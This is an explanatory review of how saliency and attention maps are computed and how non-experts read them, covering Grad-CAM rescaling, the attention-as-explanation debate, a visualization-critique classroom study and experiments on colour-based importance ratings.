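# How non-expert readers understand saliency and attention maps

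## What the maps show and what a correct reading would be

A saliency map colours each part of an input, such as the regions of a photograph or the words of a sentence, by a score for how much it mattered to an AI model's output. An attention map shows the weights with which a transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models, combines information from the parts of its input. Machine-learning researchers made both kinds of map for one another, often to find out why a model had gone wrong, but the maps also reach non-experts, meaning readers without training in machine learning. Some of these readers know the subject of the image far better than the people who built the model, as an eye specialist does with a retinal photograph. Whether they read a map correctly depends on what it can properly be taken to show, which is less than it appears to show.

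### From gradients to a red patch

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced a widely used method for images, also called Grad-CAM. The method works on convolutional networks, image classifiers that slide small filters over a picture. Each filter produces a feature map, a coarse grid of numbers recording where the filter responded and how strongly. In the last convolutional layer of VGG, one of the networks used in the paper, the grid has 14 by 14 cells. The network uses these grids to calculate a score for each possible class ("tiger cat", "boxer", "airliner") and outputs the class with the highest score.

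To explain the score for a class *c*, written $y^c$, the software works backwards. For every cell of every feature map $A^k$ it calculates a gradient: how much the score would rise if the number in that cell rose slightly. It then averages the gradients of each feature map into a single weight,

$$\alpha_k^c = \Big(\sum_{i,j} \partial y^c / \partial A^k_{ij}\Big) \Big/ Z$$

where *i* and *j* run over the rows and columns of the grid and *Z* is the number of cells. Next it multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds the results cell by cell, and replaces every negative total with zero, an operation that goes by the name ReLU:

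$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

Suppose there were only two feature maps, with weights of 0.4 and −0.3. A cell where their values are 3 and 1 gets an attribution score of 0.4 × 3 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.9. A cell where their values are 0 and 2 comes to −0.6, so its score is set to 0. Selvaraju and colleagues dropped the negatives because they wanted only the evidence in favour of a class, and they thought negative cells probably belonged to other things in the photograph. As a result, the reader cannot tell whether a blue area contributed nothing or counted against the class.

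To draw the map, the software stretches the small grid to the size of the photograph and fills the gaps by interpolation, which produces much of the soft contour along a cat's back. It also rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1, matches each one to a colour in a table, and lays the colours half-transparently over the photograph. A tutorial by fchollet (2020) in the documentation of the Keras programming library, *Grad-CAM class activation visualization*, rescales the scores before enlarging the grid and uses a colour table called "jet", which runs from dark blue through green and yellow to red. *Probing the Visualization Literacy of Vision Language Models* (2025) acknowledges that rainbow scales like this are controversial but uses one as the current norm for saliency maps.

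### Why red in one picture is not red in another

The rescaling step misleads readers the most, though it looks harmless. The Keras tutorial divides every score in a map by the map's highest score. Photograph A, with a highest raw score of 0.02, and photograph B, with a highest raw score of 2.0, therefore both end up with a highest score of 1.

| Region | Raw score | Each map on its own scale | Both maps on one scale |
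|---|---|---|---|
| Peak of A | 0.02 | 1.00 (full red) | 0.01 (dark blue) |
| Peak of B | 2.0 | 1.00 (full red) | 1.00 (full red) |
| A faint region of B | 0.02 | 0.01 (dark blue) | 0.01 (dark blue) |

The peaks of maps A and B both appear in full red, although B's peak score is a hundred times A's. The faint region of B has exactly the same score as A's peak but appears in the darkest blue. Red therefore marks the highest score within each map, and readers can't use it to compare scores between maps.

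The same goes for two maps of one photograph. The Keras tutorial draws two maps for a picture of a dog and a cat, one for "chow", which the model scores at 4.61, and one for "Egyptian cat", at 4.38. Each map shows its own highest value in full red. The two scores are close here, but the cat's map would still have a red patch if the model had scored the cat far lower, as long as any cell stayed above zero.

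A common variant, min–max rescaling, also subtracts the lowest score first. Scores that range only from 1.98 to 2.00 then fill the whole scale from blue to red, so a nearly even map looks as sharply peaked as any other. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) lists this step among the remaining weaknesses of CAM, Grad-CAM's predecessor, because the rescaled picture is not easy to interpret, even though the underlying calculation is. It adds that a single extreme value can distort the whole map.

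Maps can be made comparable by putting them on a fixed scale. *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (Tětková, Dreier and colleagues, 2024) used one scale for a whole set of maps of diseased and damaged barley grains, set at the 99th percentile of all the scores to reduce the effect of outliers. *ConEx* (2026) likewise divides by a fixed reference value so that maps can be compared across images. But the older habit of scaling each map separately persists. *CHiQPM* (2025) describes typical implementations as using the full range of colour however strong or weak the underlying activity, on the grounds that they need only show where the support for a decision lies. *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which explains how electrical power disturbances are classified, replaces the rainbow colours with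 a gentler colour table but still rescales each map by its own minimum and maximum.

Text needs a different method, and *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) describes one called integrated gradients. It starts from an empty baseline (for text, zeros in place of the numbers that stand for the words), moves to the real sentence in small steps, and accumulates each word's gradients along the way to give the word a score. These scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the sentence and the baseline. In the paper's example of a model that sorts questions by the type of answer they call for, red marks words that pushed the model towards the type it chose, blue marks words that pushed against it, and grey marks words that did neither.

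Blue therefore marks what lowered the score in these sentences, but in a Grad-CAM overlay it marks what contributed little or nothing, or possibly lowered the score. The meaning of red also varies. In the retinal photographs from the same 2017 paper, red marks what lowered the score and green marks what raised it.

### Attention weights

A transformer cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and holds a list of numbers for each. An attention layer updates the list for token *i* by mixing in information from that token and the ones before it. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, write the step as

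$$\mathbf{y}_i=\sum_{j\le i}\alpha_{ij}\,\mathbf{v}_j,\qquad \alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp(\mathbf{q}_i\cdot\mathbf{k}_j/\sqrt{d_h})}{\sum_{n\le i}\exp(\mathbf{q}_i\cdot\mathbf{k}_n/\sqrt{d_h})}$$

The model computes three vectors for every token, consisting of a query **q**, a key **k** and a value **v**. The value is the content that a token passes on to other tokens. The better token *i*'s query matches token *j*'s key, the larger the weight $\alpha_{ij}$ that token *i* gives to token *j*'s value. The weights for each token *i* sum to 1, and an attention map shows these weights.

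The weight sets the share of $\mathbf{v}_j$ that goes into the mixture, but a token's influence on the output also depends on how large $\mathbf{v}_j$ is and whether it points the same way as the rest. Cunningham and Muça Cirone therefore multiply the weight by the relative size of the value vector and by its alignment with the result. To use invented figures, a token with a weight of 0.6, a relative size of 0.1 and an alignment of 0.5 contributes 0.03, while a token with a weight of 0.2, a relative size of 2 and an alignment of 0.9 contributes 0.36. In real models, the first token of a text often gets a lot of attention but contributes very little. When they deleted tokens rated as important in four language models of seven to eight billion parameters, leaving such high-attention tokens in place, raw attention weights were the worst of four measures at predicting which deletions would hurt.

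Information also reaches the output by routes that attention weights do not record. Sundararajan and colleagues made this objection in 2017 about older, recurrent networks, where a word can also affect the output through the network's memory. Recent experiments on transformers support it too. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) forced small language models to give 16 to 24 per cent more attention to articles, prepositions and punctuation. Two models behaved as before, a third perhaps got worse, and the effects in a fourth cancelled out. They confirmed the shift in attention only over short distances in the text, so the evidence is only suggestive. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) reports a starker case in a transformer trained on number theory. The input with the largest causal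 effect on the output received almost no attention, and one of the two most attended inputs was not among the ten with the largest effects.

Researchers debated in 2019 whether attention explains a model's predictions, mostly by studying recurrent networks. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that attention weights agreed only weakly with other measures of importance, and that very different weights could often produce the same prediction. In their best-known example, a model rates a film review as negative, with most of its attention on "waste". When they shifted the attention to "was", the output stayed at 0.01. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the first finding but objected that the second relied on detaching the weights from the model that produced them. When they trained whole models to attend differently, the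 alternative weights differed less from the originals. They argued that attention could be *an* explanation without being the only one.

By 2025 and 2026, the working position was somewhere between the two. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, a review of the dispute, regard attention maps as a source of hypotheses that researchers must test by changing the model and observing the effect. For example, *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) treats attention over the sentences of a legal case as a partial explanation and checks it by removing the most attended sentences to see whether the prediction changes. From a raw attention map, a reader can safely conclude only that one part of the network, at one layer, drew most of its mixture from the highlighted tokens.

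### The intended reading

A saliency map supports a somewhat stronger conclusion, which fits in one sentence: *by this method, these parts counted most towards this model's score for this class.*

All the qualifications are necessary. "By this method" is there because methods disagree. Tětková and colleagues ran thirteen of them on their barley grains and found that the best method depended on the test. A single method also drew different maps of one grain when they divided the image into different segments. "For this class" is there because each map addresses a particular question, which the picture does not show. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, distinguish "Why husky?" from "Why husky and not shih-tzu?" and point out that fur texture may answer the second question but not help explain why the model chose "dog" over "cat". They also write that the field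 has no consensus on what saliency maps are for, so the sentence above describes only the most common type of map.

Saying that part of an input "counted" toward the output is ambiguous. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) note in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* that people often take it causally, expecting the output to change more if a high-scoring word is changed than if a low-scoring one is. Actual methods measure something weaker. A gradient, for example, describes the effect of a tiny change, which can differ a lot from the effect of covering half the picture.

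The software will draw a map for any class the user names, so a map does not show that the object is present or that the model has found it. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a dog and a cat, imperceptibly to a human eye, until the network gave "airliner" a probability above 99.99 per cent and "boxer" a probability of about 10⁻²⁰. The Grad-CAM map for "boxer" still highlighted the dog. They presented this as a sign that the method is robust, but it also shows lay readers that a red patch can fall on an object the model has all but ruled out. In another test, they used a low maximum score as the sign that a category was absent, but rescaling the map to a maximum of 1 removes that information.

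A sensible-looking map also doesn't mean that the model is right. Selvaraju and colleagues looked at photographs that VGG had misclassified and found that the maps made even odd mistakes seem reasonable. Their maps for a model that answers questions about pictures can also make different answers seem reasonable. When the model is asked about the colour of a fire hydrant, the map for "red" marks the red base and the map for "yellow" marks the yellow cap, so each answer looks well supported.

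The map also doesn't show that the marked region would be enough by itself to produce the model's answer. According to Schuff and colleagues, a highlight can serve either as a summary that fully accounts for the decision or as one of several pieces of evidence supporting it. A reader who assumes the first will expect the model to give the same answer if shown only the red region, but computing a Grad-CAM map doesn't involve testing this.

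The map also doesn't show why the highlighted part mattered. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes explanations that locate evidence in an image from those that identify the concept it represents, and a heat map only locates it. In work by Selvaraju and colleagues, the maps for a classifier of doctors and nurses highlighted faces and hairstyles. They inferred that the classifier had learned a gender stereotype, but had to check the training images to support this. In those images, 78 per cent of the doctors were men and 93 per cent of the nurses were women. After they added female doctors and male nurses, accuracy on a more balanced test rose from 82 to 90 per cent. The map gave them a good lead, but a reader who saw only red on a face could not have told whether the classifier was using hair, sex, expression or the absence of a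 surgical mask.

### An unfaithful map and a misread map

A reader can form a false belief about a model either because the map is inaccurate or because the reader misunderstands an accurate map.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define the faithfulness of an explanation, here the map, as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. They distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. An explanation can have either without the other. Faithfulness is hard to measure because nobody can observe the model's true reasoning directly, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls it an open validation problem. Researchers use stand-in tests that rest on different assumptions and can give different results. Selvaraju and colleagues, for example, covered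 patches of 2,510 images, recorded how much the network's score changed, and compared the changes with the maps. The rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.208 for CAM. This supports their conclusion that Grad-CAM was more faithful, but both values are far below 1, which would be perfect agreement.

Schuff and colleagues stress that people may misunderstand even an entirely faithful map, so in their main experiment they coloured words with random scores that came from no model. They tested whether people recover the importance that the colour displays. Many other studies show people maps from real models and then ask what they believe about the model. If the belief is false, we can't tell from the study alone whether the map or the reader is at fault.

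Researchers measure how people read a map in four main ways, each of which captures something different. The most direct is the importance rating. Schuff and colleagues pointed to a word in a coloured sentence and asked people to rate how important it had been to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7. This tests almost only whether people recover the displayed score.

Forward simulation is a more demanding task, in which people see an input with its explanation and predict the model's output. It rests on the idea that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) states this idea for the explanations that language models write of themselves. When people predict well, that is good evidence that the map is useful and that they read it competently. Poor predictions are harder to interpret, because the task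 may only have needed information that no map of this kind contains.

In the third kind of study, people judge whether the model is right, or which of two models to rely on. Selvaraju and colleagues showed 54 paid online workers maps from two networks that had given the same correct answer, and asked which network seemed more reliable. On a scale from −2 to 2, the workers favoured the more accurate network by 1.27 when the maps came from a sharper variant of Grad-CAM, and by 1.00 when they came from an older method. The effect is real, but the maps are not meant to show reliability, so a reader could do well on this task just by choosing the network with the tidier map.

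The last measure is self-report, where people state how well they understood a map, how much they trust the model or which of several maps they prefer. Self-reports are the easiest data to collect, but they measure how convincing people find a map, which Jacovi and Goldberg call plausibility. A person who wrongly takes the red patch as proof that the model found the dog may still report perfect understanding.

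## Classroom evidence on what beginners expect of a good visualization

People who have never seen a saliency map have seen other graphics, such as weather maps, election charts and, since 2020, maps of infections, and they bring habits from these to the new picture. Teachers of data visualization have a practical reason to identify these habits. In *Surfacing Misconceptions Through Visualization Critique*, Fox and Scott (2020) describe a homework assignment they designed for this purpose at the University of California, San Diego. The graphics they discuss are mostly from the news and include no saliency maps, so the paper bears on saliency maps only by analogy. But it offers a way to work out what a correct reading of any graphic depends on, and some ideas about where beginners go wrong.

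### Audience, task and communicative context

Introductory courses usually teach which visual features carry data well. For example, readers compare positions along a line more accurately than shades of a colour. The cognitive scientists Fox and Scott accept this as a starting point but want students to consider audience, task and communicative context too. The audience is the graphic's intended readers, with their prior knowledge, beliefs and skills. The task is what the designer expects those readers to do with the graphic. The communicative context is the designer's purpose, which may be to inform, persuade, mislead, record or educate. Readers can often infer this purpose from where the graphic appears.

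Their example comes from weather forecasting. A ten-day forecast of temperature and rain helps the public plan their activities. A spaghetti plot, which shows many forecast runs as tangled lines on one map, helps meteorologists predict cyclones. The plot would baffle most people, but that isn't a flaw, because its designer made it for meteorologists.

### The assignment

Fox and Scott set the assignment in spring 2020, in the second week of a ten-week online course. Each of their 38 students chose two published graphics, one that seemed effective and one that did not, and critiqued each. The students had to name the intended audience and purpose, describe the data and how the graphic showed it, and assess how well the design served its purpose. They posted their critiques on a course forum, where they could read and comment on each other's.

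The instructors looked for common errors and built a lesson around them, with counterexamples such as the two weather graphics. Two weeks after the assignment, the students went back to their critiques and described how their idea of an effective graphic had changed. Fox and Scott do not report what the students wrote this time, so we don't know whether the lesson changed their minds.

### What the students believed

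Fox and Scott write in their introduction that beginners often assume good visualizations are dense, easy to read and reflections of "truth". They offer this as an observation from their teaching, not as a result of the assignment. Of the three assumptions, only ease of reading also appears among the misconceptions they document with quotations from the 2020 class.

Fox and Scott write that the most pervasive misconception was that a good graphic must be easy to understand immediately. Students praised graphics that made sense "at a glance" and faulted one because "at first glance there is just too much going on". Fox and Scott grant that each of these judgments may have been right about the particular graphic, but they object to the general rule behind them, which fails for graphics made for experts or for slow study.

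Students also tended to think that a graphic's audience is anyone interested in its topic. One wrote that a graph of COVID-19 diagnosis rates was for "anyone who wants information about the current situation", although it appeared in an article about the pandemic's economic impact and supported the journalist's argument on that subject. Another thought a graph of causes of death was for "the entire world". Some did better, including one who noticed that a map of cases in Cuyahoga County appeared in a local newspaper and had district labels that would mean something only to residents, and correctly concluded that the map was for them.

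The remaining misconception was that the purpose of a graphic is to convey the data values in it. To explain the error, Fox and Scott draw on the levels of reading in Wainer's *Understanding Graphs and Tables* (1992). Wainer, following the French cartographer Jacques Bertin, distinguished three levels of question about a graph. An elementary question is about a single value, such as how many cases a county had. An intermediate question is about a trend or an outlier among several points, such as whether cases rose through March. An overall question is about the structure of the whole, such as whether coastal counties followed a different course from inland ones. Fox and Scott mention only single values and relationships between values, and they think beginners often assume that an effective graphic must make the single values easy to read.

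Fox and Scott's one example is a heatmap. A student wrote that if a map of COVID-19 cases in the United States had used other colours, readers might "decipher the information better" instead of having "the immediate thought of this [area] is bad". Fox and Scott take this as a demand for precise case numbers, whereas the news article used the map to reinforce its story that Florida was a "hot mess". But the student evidently got that message, and may have understood the map's purpose and disliked it because the colours led readers to judge an area before they had learnt anything about it.

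### How much one class can show

Fox and Scott don't report how many critiques expressed each belief. If all 38 students wrote both critiques, there were 76, and a given belief could have appeared in ten of them or in sixty. They also describe no procedure for classifying what the students wrote.

The assignment could have encouraged some beliefs and hidden others. Before writing, the students had lectures and readings on how graphics encode data. The instructions told them to use these ideas, and their grade depended partly on citing the course literature. Students who have just learnt to ask whether a design encodes its data effectively will naturally write about whether readers can get the data out. The instructions also said that the author of a visualization "tries to convey a point of view", which would discourage students from writing that a graphic simply shows the truth. None of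 the students quoted in the paper wrote this, but that is weak evidence that they didn't believe it.

The critiques are evidence against the idea that beginners think a good graphic is a dense one, since a student who thought so would not complain of "too many visual marks."

To measure how common such beliefs are, researchers would need a test that offers each one as a tempting wrong answer. Lamkin, Patel and Battle (2026), in *What Do Visualization Instructors Want Students to Learn?*, have drafted one with 14 multiple-choice questions, based on the syllabi of 38 courses and interviews with 10 instructors. They know of tests for misreadings of charts, but of none that covers misconceptions about design. They present theirs as a theory for others to check in classrooms, so it does not yet show how common the beliefs are.

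One later study, *Do You See What I See?* (Quadri, Adorno and colleagues, 2024), did count how often readers understood what a designer had meant. The researchers took 60 graphs from the news and government websites, rebuilt them with different data, and inferred each designer's aim from the accompanying text. They asked 24 people on a university campus, 19 of them students, to describe 12 graphs each. Only 117 of the 288 responses, or 41 per cent, fully matched the aim, and ten people gave 92 of those. Many of the other responses missed only details. The researchers had also removed the titles, captions and annotations, from which newspaper readers learn much of what the designer wants them to see.

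In the same study, Quadri and colleagues' participants tended to report, without prompting, changes over time in line graphs and correlations in scatterplots, which are intermediate readings in Wainer's scheme. People may see a trend in a graphic even if they hold the misconception that it should give them exact values.

### Density and truth in other studies

Other researchers have measured something close to the beliefs in Fox and Scott's introduction, and found that both novices and experts sometimes favour dense graphics. Hegarty, Smallman and Stull (2012), in *Choosing and Using Geospatial Displays*, tested undergraduates on weather maps. Students were slower and less accurate when the maps showed variables the task did not require, yet they favoured complex, realistic-looking maps about a third of the time. Complex maps also slowed experienced meteorologists and caused errors, but the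 meteorologists were more likely than the students to want extra weather variables. They may have had good reason. The Association for Psychological Science's *For Map Users Less May Be More* explains that a crowded map can delay a judgement about one variable but help a forecaster anticipate tomorrow's weather.

Members of the public often prefer simpler charts with less information. Elhamdadi, Stefkovics and colleagues (2023), in *Vistrust*, showed 543 people in the United States charts of varying complexity and found that complex ones could lower trust. Lan and Liu (2024), in *I Came Across a Junk*, note that Wainer considered showing too little data a fault, while research with the general public found that dense graphics can overwhelm and annoy people. People can also disagree about the same graphic. When McKinley, Pandey and Ottley (2025), in *Trustworthy by Design*, asked people to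 explain which graphics they trusted, one complained that an infographic about basketball had "too much information" and another ranked it first because it had "tons of information".

There is less direct evidence that people believe visualizations are truthful. *Data Visualization Influencers* (2026) states that people commonly perceive visualizations as neutral or objective, and *Affective Learning Objectives for Communicative Visualizations* (2022) describes an "illusion of objectivity", but both cite earlier work for this. *Why More Text is (Often) Better* (2022), a study of how much text people like on a chart, comes closer to measuring this belief. In that study, 34 participants remarked that something was misleading or biased, and 28 of their 39 comments were about charts with annotations. One participant said of a chart with little text that "it just presents the data". People may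 therefore be more suspicious of words than of the picture itself, which would matter for saliency maps because they often come with very little text.

People can doubt a chart when asked to. Participants in *The Role of Text in Visualizations* (2024) judged whether a chart's author favoured one side, and those whose own predictions disagreed with the chart thought it more biased. Beginners are not the only people who believe in neutral graphics. According to *A Critical Reflection on the Values and Assumptions in Data Visualization* (2026), much visualization research aims to show data neutrally and without distortion. The data journalists interviewed for *Deconstructing Implicit Beliefs in Visual Data Journalism* (2025) held contradictory beliefs about objectivity.

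An older theory might explain how one person could want a graphic to be easy to read, true and dense. Smallman and St. John, who had tested displays for the US Navy, describe in *Naive Realism* (2005) a folk belief that seeing is easy, accurate and complete. Fox and Scott do not cite them, but "easy to read", "truth" and "dense" closely match these three ideas. A view from a window feels full of detail and takes no effort to see. Someone who expects the same of a graphic may welcome detail until the graphic takes effort to read, and then complain of clutter.

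Smallman and St. John found that users preferred realistic three-dimensional icons of ships and aircraft, although they identified plain military symbols better. If people tend to trust realistic displays too much, saliency maps on photographs should attract a lot of misplaced faith, because they look more like a scene than a bar chart does. This is an inference, since the experiments concerned military displays.

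### Who counts as a novice

Researchers use the word "novice" loosely. Burns, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Who Do We Mean When We Talk About Visualization Novices?*, examined 79 visualization papers, published between 1997 and 2022, whose titles or abstracts used "novice", "non-expert", "general public" or a variant of "layperson". Only 15 defined their term explicitly. One group of researchers meant people who could use a computer but had no programming experience. Another meant people who made charts for work without training in data analysis or statistics. Some papers counted designers as novices, while others contrasted them with novices. One paper included subject experts among its non-experts, which is also the sensible usage for saliency maps.

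The studies' participants were a narrower group than the word "novice" suggests. Of 49 studies, 15 used only students, 5 combined students with one other group, and 10 recruited online workers. About half did not state where their participants lived, and 15 of the 25 that did had sampled only people in the United States. Burns and colleagues suspect that students, who resemble the researchers testing them, may understand a graphic's intended meaning more often than other novices would.

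The same doubt applies to the San Diego class. Its students were beginners in visualization, but Fox and Scott do not report whether any had studied machine learning, so some may have known too much about it to count as non-expert readers of saliency maps.

Burns and colleagues also criticise the habit of defining novices by what they lack, because it makes training seem the obvious remedy when it might be better to change the graphic. The same criticism applies to the word "misconception". Customers who open an app on the bus want to understand its pictures at a glance. A designer who knows this but shows them a picture that needs study has misjudged the audience.

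### One heatmap in two settings

Suppose a model sorts photographs of moles into "melanoma" and "benign", and its developers draw a Grad-CAM map for "melanoma" over one of the photographs. A red patch covers the upper half of the mole and fades through yellow and green into blue on the surrounding skin.

In a research paper, this map is one panel among twelve. The readers are other machine-learning researchers, many of whom know that the software has scaled each panel to its own highest score. They check whether the red tends to fall on the moles or on something irrelevant, such as a doctor's ruler. The authors use the figure partly to persuade reviewers that their model relies on sensible evidence. The caption names the method and the class. A sceptical reader may wonder how the authors chose the twelve photographs, but can still understand the intended meaning, that by this method, these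 parts counted most towards this model's score for melanoma.

Now a company puts the same panel in a phone app, without the caption, under the words "Your result". The audience is a person worried about a mole, whose task is to decide whether to see a doctor. The communicative context is unclear, because the company may want to inform its customers, reassure them or make the app look advanced.

The map doesn't help with the new task because it doesn't show how likely melanoma is. The customer may well conclude that the red part of the mole is cancerous. This mistake would be understandable, because the colour over a town on a rainfall map shows the weather there.

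Readers do look for clues about who made a graphic and why. *Visualization Vibes* (2025), a later study that Fox co-wrote, found in interviews that people infer the identity and character of a graphic's makers from its design, even when they cannot read its message, and that these inferences affect how they receive the graphic. The customer may therefore form a view of the company from the look of the heatmap, but cannot learn from that look what the colours measure.

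Wainer's levels help sort out which questions readers can answer from the panel. It is poor for elementary questions, such as what score a particular pixel has. The colours are only relative, and if a 14-by-14 grid covers a photograph 224 pixels wide, each block of 16 by 16 pixels has only one calculated score. The map is much better for intermediate questions, such as whether the mole counted for more than the skin around it. To answer the overall question of whether the model generally relies on moles or on rulers, readers need maps of many photographs and further tests of the model.

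### Four predictions about saliency maps

Four predictions follow if non-experts read saliency maps with the beliefs that Fox and Scott describe. Fox and Scott don't make these predictions themselves, and some are better supported than others.

People who think that graphics reflect the truth will probably take the map as a fact about the world, when it is a fact about a model. They would say that red marks the diseased part of the mole. To test this, a researcher could show two groups the same mole, with red on the upper half for one group and on the lower half for the other, and ask everyone to outline the diseased tissue. Outlines that follow the red would support the prediction but not prove it, because a person who knows that a model is accurate can reasonably use its map as a hint about the mole. The researcher should therefore also tell some participants that the model got this mole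 wrong, and see whether they still follow the red.

The classroom evidence most strongly supports the prediction that non-experts will expect a saliency or attention map to be clear at a glance. If this is right, they will look at the map briefly, ignore any caption or colour key, and report that they have understood it. If they find it hard, they will blame the map. Self-reports alone can't test this prediction, which would fail if people asked what the colours stood for before answering questions about the map.

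People who believe that graphics exist to convey data values will probably *read the colours as exact values*. A test could show people two maps whose peaks are equally red but have very different raw scores, then ask which peak counted for more. People who read colours as values would answer that the two counted equally, but the correct answer is that the maps do not show which counted for more. The evidence for this prediction is weak, because Fox and Scott's only quotation is ambiguous and Quadri and colleagues' participants often described patterns when they were not asked for values.

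The last prediction, that people will *take more colour as more evidence*, is the least secure. If a dense graphic seems to contain more information, a map with a larger red area may seem to show that the model had more evidence for its answer or was more confident in it. The area of red is a bad guide to either. When the software divides every score by the highest one, a map whose scores are all nearly equal turns red almost everywhere, even if all of them are tiny. An experimenter could test the prediction by keeping the model's stated confidence the same, varying only the size of the red patch, and asking participants how strong the evidence was. The result could also be the opposite, since the students who disliked having "too much going on" might think a larger patch means the model was less confident.

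## Experiments on reading importance from colour

To draw the right conclusion from a saliency map, a reader must first see which parts it marks as important, and roughly how important. The colours are meant to show this, but when Schuff and colleagues tested it in 2022 with coloured text, they found that people's answers also depended on things unrelated to the colour, such as the number of letters in a word.

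### Random colours on 150 sentences

In the main experiment, 50 online workers each read 150 short sentences from English customer reviews. A model was supposedly judging whether each sentence was positive or negative. Every word appeared in a box shaded between white and full red. Participants rated how important one randomly chosen word in each sentence was to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7, giving 7,500 ratings in total. The shading was based on random scores that differed from person to person, so a word's colour was unrelated to its length or meaning. If people still rated longer words higher, colour could not be the reason.

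No rating in this experiment is right or wrong, because nobody can say whether a half-saturated word deserves a 4 or a 5. Schuff and colleagues therefore looked at whether anything else shifts the ratings of words that have the same colour. They used an ordinal generalized additive mixed model, which is less forbidding than its name. It treats each rating as a rounded report of a feeling of importance, *u*, on a continuous hidden scale, and it builds that feeling up as a sum:

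$$u = f_1(\text{colour}) + f_2(\text{word length}) + f_3(\text{sentence length}) + \dots + \text{adjustments}$$

Each *f* is a curve whose shape the software estimates from the ratings, so an effect can rise and then fall. A flat curve means that the factor makes no difference. The adjustments are for individual people and sentences. Participants differed widely in how high their ratings were overall and in how steeply they responded to colour. The software also estimates where on the hidden scale one rating gives way to the next. A word with *u* between 3.29 and 5.15 would most likely get a 4, and a word between 5.15 and 7.1 a 5, so moving a rating by one point takes a change of about 2 in *u*.

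Colour had by far the strongest influence on ratings. Its F statistic, which grows with the evidence that a curve is not flat, was about 729, compared with about 4.2 for word length, 2.1 for order of display, 1.8 for sentence length and 1.6 for sentiment. F does not measure the size of an effect, but the estimated curve for colour also covers a much wider range than any other. Ratings rose with saturation almost all the way to full red, so people's readings, though distorted, were not arbitrary.

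Word length distorted the ratings, which rose up to about eight letters and then fell. Schuff and colleagues attribute the rise to the size of the box, which grows with every letter, but cannot fully explain the fall. Words in longer sentences got lower ratings, perhaps because a longer sentence contains more shades and makes people hold back their highest ratings. Ratings also rose gradually during the experiment and were still rising at the 150th sentence. The researchers suspect that people begin cautiously, to leave room for stronger colours later. A customer who sees a single map in an app would be like a participant at the start of the experiment, when ratings were lower.

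Readers rated strongly positive or negative words as more important than neutral words of the same colour, probably because they relied partly on their own view of what matters in a review.

Participants also rated a word lower for the same shade of red when other words in the sentence were redder, and some wrote that they were comparing the words with one another. This counts against the prediction that non-experts read colours as exact values. Comparing words distorted the ratings in this experiment, because full red always stood for a score of 1. But the scores in many real maps are only meaningful relative to the map's highest score, so comparing the parts with one another is the correct way to read them.

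Some of these effects may not be misreadings. Participants were asked what they thought about the model, and someone could see that "the" is bright red and still doubt that the model relied on it. Since the scores were random, that doubt would have been justified. The higher ratings for emotional words may therefore reflect disbelief in the map as much as trouble reading it. This explanation works less well for word length, and a later trial with bars makes it unlikely.

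### Repeating the experiment

Schuff and colleagues repeated the experiment with 25 German speakers, who gave 3,750 ratings. The sentences were longer, the scores were again random, and the model's supposed task was fact-checking. Colour, word length, sentence length and display order also affected these ratings, although the curves had somewhat different shapes. For example, the effect of word length levelled off at about 15 letters, whereas in English it began to fall after eight.

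There were also new effects. Words written entirely in capitals scored 1.9 higher on the hidden scale than lower-case words, or about one rating point, although the estimate is very uncertain. Expressions of time such as "today" scored 1.7 higher than punctuation marks of the same colour, and numerals scored 1.4 higher. Schuff and colleagues suggest that times and numbers matter more for checking a fact than for judging a review. If so, readers' ratings again partly reflected their own ideas about how to do the model's task.

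Random scores help separate the effect of colour from other influences, but the scores in real maps aren't random. In a third experiment, the researchers coloured English review sentences with integrated gradients from a sentiment model. Sixty people gave 9,000 ratings, a third of them on ordinary coloured text and the rest on two alternative designs. On the ordinary text, word length and rank again affected the ratings, as did how common a word was. Sentence length, order of display and sentiment had no clear effect, though sentiment came close to significance (p = 0.06). With about 3,000 ratings instead of 7,500, the experiment was less able to detect small effects.

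*Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, 2023) reports two more experiments, which used 150 sentences from Wikipedia and a fact-checking task. In one, 64 people saw random scores, and in the other, 36 people saw scores from SHAP, a method that compares a word's effect on the output with an average case. The table shows which factors had a statistically significant effect in each experiment.

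| Factor | Schuff and colleagues: English, random | German, random | English, integrated gradients | Jacovi and colleagues: Wikipedia, random | Wikipedia, SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word length | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Order of display | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Sentence length | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Rank of the word's colour | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| Capital letters | no | yes | no | yes | no |
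| Sentiment | yes | not reported | no | not reported | not reported |

Word length is the only feature that distorted readers' judgements every time. The evidence is weakest for sentiment, which bears most directly on what readers believe about the model, with one clear result and one that narrowly missed significance. Jacovi and colleagues write that they reproduced the effect of capital letters with both random and SHAP scores, but in their statistics the effect is significant only for the random scores (p = 0.04, compared with 0.71 for SHAP).

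How far colour outweighed the other factors also varied. In the Wikipedia experiment with random scores, colour had an F statistic of 581, compared with 22 for display order and 16 for word length. With SHAP scores, the three figures were 19, 6 and 4. The smaller number of participants must explain part of the drop. Another likely reason is that random scores fill the whole range from white to red evenly, whereas SHAP scores do not, so participants saw less variation in colour. In the 2022 experiment with integrated gradients, however, colour still had an F statistic of 283, so real scores don't always weaken its influence this much.

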